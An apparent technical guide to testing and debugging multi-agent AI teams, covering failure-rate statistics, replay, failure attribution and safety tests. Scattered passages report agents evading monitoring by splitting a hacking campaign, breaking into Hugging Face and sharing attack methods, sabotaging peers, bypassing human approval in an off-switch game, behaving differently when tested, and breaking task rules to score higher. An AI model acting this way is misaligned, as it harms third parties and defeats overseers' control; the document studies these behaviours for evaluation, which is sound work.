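| Clean runs | One-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about thirty runs, 3/*n* is a good approximation. The 95% describes the method: a tester who always calculates the bound in this way will set it below the true rate at most 5% of the time. (Some studies, including Destefanis and Aste's, give two-sided intervals, in which no failures in ten runs corresponds to an upper limit of 31%.)

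Whether a bound of 1% per run is low enough depends on how often the team will run. A team that fails in exactly 1% of runs has a 63% chance of at least one failure in a hundred runs.

The tester should fix the number of runs before starting. If one of the 299 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and getting it back to 1% would take 473 runs in total with no further failures. A tester who changes nothing after a failure and repeats the series until one has no failures has not established the bound, because the earlier runs also count.

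The number of runs needed becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a system produces harmful output either once in 1,000 trials or once in 2,000, with both rates equally likely beforehand. After 520 clean trials, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If both rates were ten times higher, the same 520 clean trials would be strong evidence, favouring the lower rate by almost fourteen to one.

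Kaur's calculation also suggests that a tester with a limited budget can learn more from tests that an unsafe system fails much more often than a safe one than from simply adding runs. If an unsafe team fails a certain test 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, a single clean run is nine times as likely to come from the safe team. These percentages are illustrative, and a tester would need evidence for them, but they show why a test that creates the conditions for a suspected failure can be as informative as thousands of ordinary runs.

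### What the bound covers

The calculation applies only to the conditions from which the runs came. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluation methods, found no false alarms among 20 components. It reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, but warns that this limit is not guaranteed to hold for kinds of component outside the sample.

For an agent team, the sampled conditions include the model version, prompts, tools, team size, tasks and period of collection. Changing any of these creates a new configuration that needs its own runs. If a tester runs four agents on invoices and sees no failure in 299 runs, the 1% bound doesn't apply to eight agents, or to the same four with access to email. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. More runs of the same test don't correct this, because the error comes from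 the test conditions rather than the sample size.

### When thirty runs are worth eight

The formula for the bound assumes independent runs, but the two collections on the shared specification show that this assumption can be badly wrong. If ten runs took place on the same day and shared some influence, the tenth provides less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that lies between groups (here, collections) instead of within them. If ρ is 0, runs in the same collection are no more alike than runs from different ones, and if ρ is 1, all runs in a collection are the same. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that perfectly correlated results within a group of related test questions count as a single observation, while uncorrelated results each count in full.

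Between these extremes, the effective number of runs is

total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ),

where *m* is the number of runs per collection. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses this correction for repeated runs of the same programming task. With three collections of ten runs and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the thirty runs carry about as much information as eight independent ones.

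| Arrangement of 30 runs, ρ = 0.3 | Effective runs | Approximate upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 collections of 10 | 8.1 | 31% |
| 10 collections of 3 | 18.8 | 15% |
| 30 collections of 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Adding runs to the same three collections soon stops helping, because the effective number of runs can't exceed 3 / 0.3 = 10. To reach a 1% bound with ten runs per collection, the tester would need about 1,110 runs in 111 collections. Spreading the runs over many days, with a clean environment each time, is much better, although the tester will finish fewer runs if they have to rebuild the environment before each one.

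The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. A tester can estimate the correlation for message counts from the data, but not for failures when none occurred, because the outcomes don't vary, and the two correlations may differ. The corrected bounds are also approximate, because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of a series without failures. It helps to calculate the bound for several values of ρ and see whether the decision changes.

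The usual shortcut for error bars, which assumes the average follows a normal distribution, is especially misleading here. If there are no failures, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the shortcut for fewer than a few hundred data points. For small samples in groups, it recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups, which requires the tester to state assumptions about how much the groups differ.

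A high value of the same correlation can be a good sign when runs are grouped differently. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) groups runs by task, so a high value means that most of the variation comes from differences between tasks and that the agent behaves consistently when it repeats one. Anyone reporting this correlation should therefore always state how the runs were grouped.

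### Comparing two configurations

Testers often want to know whether a new prompt or model makes a team better. Finding out can take many runs, even for a single agent. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a standard set of 500 programming tasks. The score of a single configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Many papers claim improvements of about that size based on one run.

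Averaging over 500 tasks removes some of the noise, but someone who cares about only one task can't do that. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on the accuracy measure, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six combinations' averages (0.0095). With three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimate that comparing the agents reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

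The study also shows how a small sample can miss bad behaviour. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, including the seven with the highest scores. If every run had the same 3.2% chance of breaking the rules, ten runs would include no violations about 72% of the time. A tester who ran many attempts and kept the one with the best score would probably have picked a rule-breaker, so it is important to check for violations before comparing results.

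These figures are for single agents. They may well be too low for a team, where message order adds another source of variation.

### Testing for coordination beyond the sum of the agents

A dense network shows that agents exchanged many messages, but the agents might have acted the same way without those messages. Some researchers use information theory to test whether a group has structure that its members' separate behaviour can't explain.

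The basic quantity is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that agents carry about an outcome into three types. Unique information is available from one agent only. Redundant information is available from any of several agents. Synergistic information is available only from several agents together. For two agents, the total is

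total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic.

Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails at random, and the outcome is whether they match. Knowing one agent's choice doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both determines it, so the whole bit of information is synergistic. If both agents instead report the same coin toss, and the outcome is the result of that toss, the whole bit is redundant.

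Riedl and Rosas propose calling a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This differs from the practical definition, under which a behaviour is emergent if it was absent when the agents worked alone.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the idea to a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They can't message each other and don't know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten adjust in the same way, the sum swings back and forth past the target, so they need to adjust differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts: plain instructions, instructions with a personality for each agent, and a personality plus advice to think about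 what the others might do.

He used two main tests. The "emergence capacity" test takes two agents at a time and measures how much synergistic information their current guesses carry about their next guesses. The "practical criterion" measures how well the whole group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts that next error separately. A positive score suggests that the group's error carries predictive information beyond what the agents' separate guesses provide. A negative score is harder to interpret, because if several agents carry the same information, the test subtracts it several times and may hide real synergy.

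Short records always appear to contain some information by chance, so the scores mean little without a comparison. Riedl recalculated them on shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any stable roles, and shuffling blocks of rounds breaks up the longer-term connection between agents. He also compared the groups with simple simulated agents that each search for the target and ignore the others.

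Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the practical criterion at the 5% significance level. About 5% would pass by chance alone, so the test can't identify coordination in a single group. The evidence comes from pooling the groups, which gave a highly significant result for all three prompts. The emergence capacity test did better, with about 32% of groups passing individually.

The result also depends on the comparison. In the main analysis, Riedl sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. When he used three categories for the emergence capacity test and removed simple trends over time, the groups with plain prompts and with personalities passed, but the groups told to think about others did not. When he compared the groups with the simulated searchers instead, only the groups told to think about others passed. Riedl considers the simulated searchers the stricter comparison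 and attributes those groups' failure in the three-category test to the method's weakness with sparse data. That may be right, but two testers who each used only one of these comparisons would have drawn opposite conclusions about which prompt produces coordination.

The three prompts had similar success rates, and neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups with both did better, which fits the idea that a team needs different contributions towards a shared aim. Among the other models, the pooled test on the practical criterion was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

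To apply the method to a team that exchanges messages, a tester would also have to decide what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look and how to define redundancy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't settle any of these choices. A complete decomposition is impractical for six or more parts, so studies mostly examine pairs and can miss patterns that involve more agents.

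The tests also need an outcome that varies. All ten of the eight-agent invoice runs failed, so the agents' behaviour could not help predict whether a run would succeed or fail. The mutual information between behaviour and outcome is therefore zero, and so is the synergy, even though comparing these runs with those of the smaller teams immediately reveals the problem.

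## Replaying a run to find the cause of a failure

Message counts and networks can show that a run went badly, but they rarely show why. Rerunning the team and watching more closely often doesn't help, because the second run goes differently. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of agent teams on web tasks and reran each task three times from the start, at temperature 0. Only 68% of these reruns failed in the same way as the original. To study a particular failure, an engineer needs a way to return to the run where it happened.

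### Record and replay

Record and replay, an old method for debugging ordinary programs, can also be used on agents. The models, tools and outside services are unpredictable, but the code that connects them should always do the same thing when it receives the same inputs. Developers can therefore replay a run by saving what the unpredictable parts returned and running the connecting code again with those saved outputs.

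1. While the team works, the runtime saves every model request with its response and every tool call with its result. It also saves other external input, such as a user's message, and every scheduling decision, including which agent ran next and when each message reached its recipient.
2. The runtime saves the starting point too: the task, files, code and settings.
3. To replay the run, the engineer restores the starting point and starts the connecting code.
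4. When the code reaches a model or tool call, the replay software intercepts it and compares the request with the recorded one at the same position. If they match, it returns the recorded result without contacting the model or tool.
5. If they don't match, the replay stops and reports the first difference.

In a replay of the invoice team's run, the software supplies the tax agent's original output instead of running its model again. The runtime delivers that output at the same point in the sequence, so the formatting agent has the same context as before.

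SymTrace, the replay software of Luan and colleagues, checks the recorded order of events but doesn't enforce it. If two agents working in parallel finished in a different order during the replay, SymTrace would presumably stop because of the mismatch. Replaying a peer-to-peer team reliably therefore requires a runtime that can also deliver messages in the recorded order.

### Four conditions

Luan and colleagues state four conditions for their replay guarantee:

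1. The task, starting state, code and configuration stay fixed.
2. The connecting code is deterministic, so the same state, input and returned result always lead to the same next state.
3. The recording includes every model response, tool result, external input and scheduling decision that affects the team's state.
4. The software returns a recorded result only after checking the request's position and content, and it separately checks each replayed step against the original.

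When these conditions hold, replay reconstructs the run's logical history: the messages the agents saw, the results they received, the decisions that followed and the order of events. It doesn't reproduce network delays or the exact timing of processes. Once the recorded results end and live model calls resume, the run can differ from the original because the model may write something new.

Replaying a recorded reply doesn't repeat the original action's effects outside the team. For example, replaying a reply that confirms a new customer account doesn't create the account again. If the live part of the run needs the account, the engineer has to restore it by other means.

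When Luan and colleagues replayed each run up to the failing step and then continued live, the same failure occurred 81% of the time, compared with 68% for full reruns. In 71% of cases, the replay covered only two or three recorded events, so nearly everything was live. The advantage over a rerun was about 10 percentage points in these cases and 26 points where the replay covered at least nine events. In one case Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the same request after the replay because it had received too many. (A language model judged whether two failures were the same. A second check of 72 of its decisions agreed with 64.)

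### State missing from the recording

The third condition is easy to break without noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested it in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved snapshots of 24 states and continued the run from each restored snapshot. The restored snapshots were identical to the saved ones, yet the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate.

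The snapshots had left out the program's position in its random number sequence. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored that position, all 24 continuations matched at both failure rates.

Testers need to compare a replay with the original run step by step. Comparing restored copies only with each other would have missed the error. Five copies of each snapshot agreed in all 24 states because all five resumed from the same wrong position. The final score didn't reveal the error either, since the script retried failed calls until they succeeded.

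Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, audited a larger set of real agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps that agents operate by writing code. They took all 71 failed runs in an old archive and reran the recorded code without calling a model. A replay passed only if the printed output, the changes to the databases and the test verdict all matched in two attempts. Under the declared settings, 42 of the 71 passed. When they reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 passed.

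Much of this gap came from differences in printed text about when login tokens expired. When the comparison covered only the database changes and the verdict, 66 runs passed under the declared settings and 70 passed with the resets. The remaining four had real differences in the stored data.

Two reconstructions can pass every check and still behave differently afterwards. In one case, both versions of a run passed and had matching databases. When Liu and Lu then sent each the same request for a password-reset code, the visible replies matched but the stored data differed, because the random-number generators were in different positions. Resetting the generator doesn't always solve this, since it changes how the program runs and may not match what the original did. The audit used archived code from single agents, so it didn't test peer-to-peer teams, where a replay must also restore message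 order, shared files and unread messages.

### Testing new code on an old failure

Replay can also show whether fixing a tool would have prevented a recorded incident. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) tests this by returning recorded results for some calls and running the others live with new code. In one of its six test incidents, a customer wanted a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent entered that figure as the number of shares and sold about $190,000 worth. The replay sends the same mistaken request to the revised tool, which should now refuse it.

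Their tests rejected the faulty tool and accepted the corrected one in all six incidents. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see which ones the tests would catch. The tests caught 51, and none of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. When the replay used recorded results for every call, including calls to the changed tool, the tests caught none of the changes because the changed code never ran.

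Replaying all the calls gave identical results in 20 repetitions. This confirms that the mechanism works, but the models were simulated and always gave the same answers. Each incident had three steps and no routing between agents. Chronicle doesn't record parallel tool calls. It checks how often each type of call occurs but not the order of different types, so it could miss a swap between two calls of different types. This is a serious gap for a team whose result depends on the order in which agents receive messages.

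### Removing a message and continuing live

Engineers can use counterfactual replay to test whether a message caused a failure. The engineer restores the state from just before the message, changes or removes the message, and lets the agents continue with live models. For example, to test the tax agent's note about rounding, the engineer returns to the moment before the formatting agent reads the note, deletes it, and checks the invoice the team then produces.

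The engineer has to restore the run to a point before the formatting agent acted on the note, because deleting the note from the agent's context doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to its code. The engineer also has to remove copies of the note from broadcasts and shared files, or the information may still reach the agent.

Deleting text shortens the context, which could itself affect the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe three alternatives: correcting the error, replacing the text with harmless text of the same length, or keeping the words and changing the apparent sender. In an experiment they cite, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory instead of their own earlier reasoning.

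A single changed outcome is weak evidence, because the continuation is random. Suppose the team fails half the time from this point whether or not the note is there. If the engineer deletes the note and continues the run once, the team still has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a success might lead the engineer to wrongly blame the note.

It is better to continue the run many times, both with and without the note. For example, the team might fail in 14 of 20 continuations with the note and 6 of 20 without it.

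| Condition | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Without the note | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |

The difference is 40 percentage points. To get an interval for the difference, one can combine the distances between each rate and the ends of its own interval. The rate with the note could be 21.9 points lower, and the rate without it could be 21.9 points higher, so the lower limit is

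40 − √(21.9² + 21.9²) ≈ 9 points.

The same calculation in the other direction gives an upper limit of about 62 points. The note probably made failure more likely, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. If the counts had been 12 and 8, the difference would have been 20 points with an interval from −10 to 46, and the experiment wouldn't have shown whether the note made failure more likely.

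Both groups must go through the same restoration, use fresh random draws and run in the same period. Even then, the result applies only to this moment in this run. The same note might be harmless in a run where the formatting agent had asked about rounding first.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows how much it matters to compare a changed run with continuations in which nothing was changed. The study collected 62 recurring failures by single agents in a simulated online shop's back office. A second model read each failed run and chose one action to replace. The original agent then continued five times after the replacement and five times after its own original action. When the agent continued from a randomly chosen step with nothing changed, it still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

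In one run, the customer's email was missing or incomplete. Seven of the models corrected the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original action. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and all five continuations failed, compared with two of five with the original refund. Five continuations are too few to measure precisely the effect of a change in one run, so the benchmark averages over all 62 runs.

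### Failures with more than one cause

An engineer who doesn't know what to replace a suspect step with can have the same model write that step again. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) does this repeatedly for each step and measures how the failure rate changes. But each new attempt also regenerates all later steps, so rewriting an irrelevant early step can appear to prevent the failure. Shah therefore looks for the last step where a new attempt still clearly changes the outcome, because new attempts at later steps do little to prevent the failure.

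This doesn't work well when two steps cause a failure only together, as the two rounding instructions did. Shah handles such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It measures how much each step adds with and without the others held at their original values, and averages the results.

In one of his test cases, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. His figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both gives a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, while keeping both guarantees failure, so the original steps together add 91 percentage points to the failure rate. Keeping only one gives a failure rate of 30%. Each step adds 21 points when the other is redrawn and 70 when the other is kept, for an average of 45.5. Crediting each step with 70 points would give a total of 140, more than the 91 they add together.

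Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps and almost none for an irrelevant third. In another three-step case, it correctly identified the middle step as decisive. Both tests used artificial systems with known causes, so they are a fair check of the arithmetic but don't show that the method is accurate on real teams. The method also doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

### Deciding which messages to replay

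Testing every message takes a lot of computation. With 20 continuations in each of the two groups, a run with 71 messages would need 71 × 40 = 2,840 continuations. Destefanis and Aste's teams of eight averaged about 71 messages per run on the shared specification.

In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a program to predict which events replay would show to be influential. It uses 13 features of the trace, such as an event's position in the communication network and whether the agents disagreed, and needs no model calls. They tested it on 163,815 events in 37 families of traces. On families it hadn't seen in training, its top five included 93% of the events that replay ranked highest, compared with 73% for an earlier version, 45% for random selection and 29% for picking the last five events.

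Testing only five messages would cut the example from 2,840 continuations to 200. But most of the traces were adapted from question-answering and similar datasets, and the replays were deterministic and only removed events. The engineer can use the ranking to choose candidates but still has to test them.

### Naming the responsible agent and step

Failure attribution is the attempt to identify the agent and the step that caused a failure, usually by having a model read the trace. This is difficult in a team because an error can spread through several agents and rounds until its origin is hard to see (Qi, Ma and colleagues, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, 2026).

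The usual benchmark is Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method in the original 2025 study identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. A later method based on causal inference identified the right step 36.2% of the time. Cha and colleagues compare several other methods on the benchmark's two parts.

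| Method | Correct step, short runs (8.7 steps on average) | Correct step, long runs (51.6 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.5% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer-8B, trained for this task | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Cha and colleagues, without a language model | 36.5% | 24.1% |

The language models in the table are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Canale and Soulis tested 13 current models, but scored them on whether their proposed repair worked instead of on agreement with a label. Compared with the unchanged continuations, the models' repairs raised the agent's success rate by 32.3 to 51.3 percentage points, with the best result from xAI's Grok 4.7. No difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In five of the 62 runs, no model's repair worked.

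Scoring by repair avoids some weaknesses of labels. People can disagree about the decisive step. In Luan and colleagues' study, all three annotators chose the same step in only 74% of cases. Canale and Soulis cite work on other benchmarks where always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. In their own benchmark, forcing one model to choose the last step reduced its score from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

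But a successful repair doesn't show that the failure had a single cause. Blaming one agent in the invoice team would be misleading, since the fault lay in how the agents' instructions fitted together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object more broadly to labels based on a finished trace, because a suspicious event may accompany a failure without causing it. One study they cite found that poor checking of results was also common in successful runs.

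### Repair or resampling?

If a team succeeds after someone edits a message, the edit may have had nothing to do with it, because each restart gives the team another chance to avoid the mistake. Luan and colleagues compared targeted repair with this kind of resampling on their 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
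| Full rerun after the team reviews its own answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step, then continue | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a random step, then continue | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, then continue with specific guidance | 1 | 20.15% |

Advice to the whole team did no better than trying again, while one targeted intervention repaired nearly three times as many failures as three reruns. This is good evidence that resampling doesn't explain the whole benefit. But no group continued from the suspicious step without guidance, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the choice of step and how much from the guidance. Four out of five failures also remained unrepaired.

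Canale and Soulis included that comparison. At the steps Grok 4.7 chose, replacing the action led to success in 55.8% of continuations, compared with about 4.5% when the original action was kept, so resampling accounted for very little of the result. However, they had selected failures that kept recurring, and resampling alone is more likely to succeed when a failure happens only occasionally.

A successful rerun does not fix the underlying weakness. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A rerun may also reach the accepted answer without sound evidence. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over a ten-year period, and the original team failed because the web pages it retrieved lacked the data. A rerun produced the accepted answer, 30%, with no better evidence and an acknowledgment that it was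 relying on general historical patterns.

A sensible first test is therefore to rerun the job a few times, unchanged, from a point before the suspect message. If most reruns succeed, another attempt may complete the current job, but future runs will carry the same risk. If nearly all fail, as the eight-agent invoice teams did, more attempts will mostly waste money, and the engineer should test a change to the message or to the instructions that led to it.

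## Tests for failures that no single agent shows

Replay helps only after a team has failed. To find failures before a team is deployed, a tester has to set up situations that might cause them, and some of these need more than one agent.

### When safe agents make an unsafe team

A property composes if a team has it whenever all its members have it. For example, if no agent can send email, alone or through another agent's tools, the team can't either. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that many properties that matter for safety don't compose. A team may lack a safety property that every member has, or have a dangerous ability that no member has. One of his examples is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Claude to split the work into tasks that looked harmless and had separate Claude agents carry them out.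 Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the division of work.

For one property there is a proof. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let a person approve or stop what it does. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. Acting has a payoff *u*, which the agent doesn't know exactly, and switching off has a payoff of 0. If the agent waits, the human, who does know *u*, approves the action with probability

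1 / (1 + e^(−*u*/β)),

where β measures how erratic the human's choices are. Waiting protects against a harmful action, but the human will sometimes stop a good one. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from either alternative. If its belief about *u* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is true exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

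An agent that is unsure enough will therefore wait, and one that is confident enough in either direction won't.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint payoff is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. The table shows the expected payoff of each combination, first for agent 1 and then for agent 2.

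| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 expects 0.39 but could get 0.41 by acting, so it acts. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. Neither agent can then gain by changing its choice, and no other combination in the table is stable. Each agent launches its own campaign because waiting would let the manager run only the other one, which the agent expects to lose money.

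The limit for a single agent also explains the change. Once agent 2 acts, agent 1's campaign changes the payoff by

0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂ = 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂.

Agent 1 expects this to be about 0.38. If the two payoffs are independent, the variance is 0.32, so the limit is only 0.16 and agent 1 no longer waits.

Agents that are each corrigible are also corrigible as a team, however many there are, if the joint payoff is the sum of their separate payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues regard this as a special case that small changes break. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action waits because this is below the limit of 0.5, but a bonus of 0.15 for acting together raises the expected payoff to 0.55, so it acts.

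The proof that agents can pass tests individually but fail as a team uses two agents that choose at the same time, can't communicate, have fixed beliefs and know each other's beliefs. Both choose whatever has the highest expected payoff, which language models may not do. The proof therefore doesn't show how often real teams fail.

Communication could lead agents to a better or worse outcome. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has a simpler game in which two nations' cyber-defence agents get 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. Both outcomes are stable, meaning neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. If one agent promised to wait and the other believed it, that would be enough for both to wait. A false warning that the other agent was about to act could lead both to act instead.

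### What single-agent tests still show

Tests of a single agent are still useful. They show how well the agent does its own part of the work, what it can do with its tools, and, if the test uses scripted messages, how it responds to a particular statement from a peer. They also provide the baseline for deciding whether a failure is emergent.

Tests of single agents can also reveal a tendency that a team then makes more dangerous. Anderson discusses a 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI company Hugging Face and shared attack methods on a hidden message board. He thinks an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat on its task. A test of one agent might have caught it looking for ways to cheat, but could not have shown what the agents could do with each other's methods or how far the behaviour would spread.

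Few developers publish tests of agent teams. According to Anderson, in August 2026 the only multi-agent tests in developers' reports on new models were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run rival businesses, and some basic tests in Anthropic's report on Opus 5.

### Split ownership

The eight-step invoice task of Destefanis and Aste is a good model for a test because the work stays the same while its division among agents changes. Each agent owned four steps in a team of two, two in a team of four and one in a team of eight. Teams of four succeeded in nine of ten runs, while teams of eight failed all ten, always over rounding. If team size made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 8,400 such comparisons.

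Every failure was at the boundary between step 7, which calculates the tax, and step 8, which formats the invoice. These steps had different owners only in the teams of eight, where each owner had half of the rounding rule and no agent was responsible for the interface. Tests of the separate steps would have passed, and the finished program ran without errors. The teams of eight also sent more messages than the teams of four, so a simple lack of communication is an unlikely explanation.

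The design changes both the number of agents and who owns steps 7 and 8. Because all ten failures were in the same place, ownership is the more likely cause. A team of seven in which one agent owned both steps would be a better check. If that team succeeded, the tester could rule out size as the main problem.

A tester can find what to test this way by reading the instructions before any run. Adjacent steps often must follow the same convention, such as for rounding, units, time zones or sort order. Any convention that the instructions divide between two agents is worth testing.

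Dividing information among agents doesn't always cause problems. In a variant of another task, one step needed a constant that appeared only in the instructions for a different step, and the agents passed it on by writing it to a file. An agent that lacks a value has a reason to ask for it. The two invoice agents had no such reason, because each one's instructions looked complete.

Destefanis and Aste also gave pairs of agents contradictory rules about whether an order with a quantity of zero was valid. The hidden tests accepted only one of the rules, and the agents didn't know which. Teams of two without a coordinator failed 37% of these runs. That figure is hard to interpret, because a team could notice the contradiction, settle it sensibly and still choose the rule that the tests rejected. It would be better to test whether the team reports the contradiction to the user, since its instructions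 don't resolve it.

### Split knowledge and lying peers

A tester can also divide facts between agents so that the wrong answer looks right to all of them. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two points in favour of candidate A, and each knows a different point in favour of B. Each agent alone knows two points for A and one for B, but together they know four for B and still only two for A.

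Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of this type, called a hidden profile. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as investments or properties, and then voted for one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often a majority chose the better option. For comparison, one agent received all the facts and decided alone.

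| Who decided | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |
| Groups using Mythos 5 | About 85% |
| Groups using the other models | 17–36% |

Most of the groups did worse than a coin toss, because the facts that all the agents knew favored the wrong answer. The single agents' results show that the models could weigh the facts once they had them, so the problem was how the agents shared information. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, in which people often don't mention what only they know, or don't press the point once the others seem to agree.

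Testers can use the trace to distinguish these two causes. If a private fact never appears in a message, the agent that had it didn't share it. If it appears and the votes don't change, the other agents gave it too little weight. A prompt that tells agents to share everything they know could help in the first case but might do little in the second.

Anthropic also tested whether an agent notices that a peer is unreliable. A listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts send it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lies at a rate the tester sets. The listener gets no warning, but a false report will eventually contradict an honest one.

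Anthropic compared the listener with two fixed strategies, one that averages all the reports and one that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. As a made-up example, if these strategies made the right decision 60% and 90% of the time, a listener that was right 75% of the time would have closed half the gap between them. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on the route decisions stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

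Only the listener is a live model, so this is a single-agent test that tells us something about teams. Scripting the scouts makes the test easy to repeat and lets the tester vary the lying rate without changing anything else. But a scripted liar doesn't adapt when the listener becomes suspicious, whereas a live agent might.

A team needs both the lying-scout test and the hidden-profile test, because telling agents to distrust each other might help with the first but hurt with the second. In a hidden profile, the group has to believe the one agent that knows a decisive fact. Anthropic also says that a general increase in scepticism would fix one problem and worsen the other.

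### Incompatible goals

One agent alone can't be in conflict with a peer, so a test for conflict needs at least two. Anthropic based its test on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents running the same model each had to convert a Python program on a shared machine to another programming language. Each had a different target language and didn't know about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of four hours for each model and sorted them by how they ended:

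- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

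Anthropic's explanation is that some agents worked out that their peers had received different instructions, while others continued to treat the conflict as hostility. Many of the agents that made peace did so through text files or notes attached to code changes, in which they apologised, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. A runtime that recorded only direct messages would have missed these negotiations.

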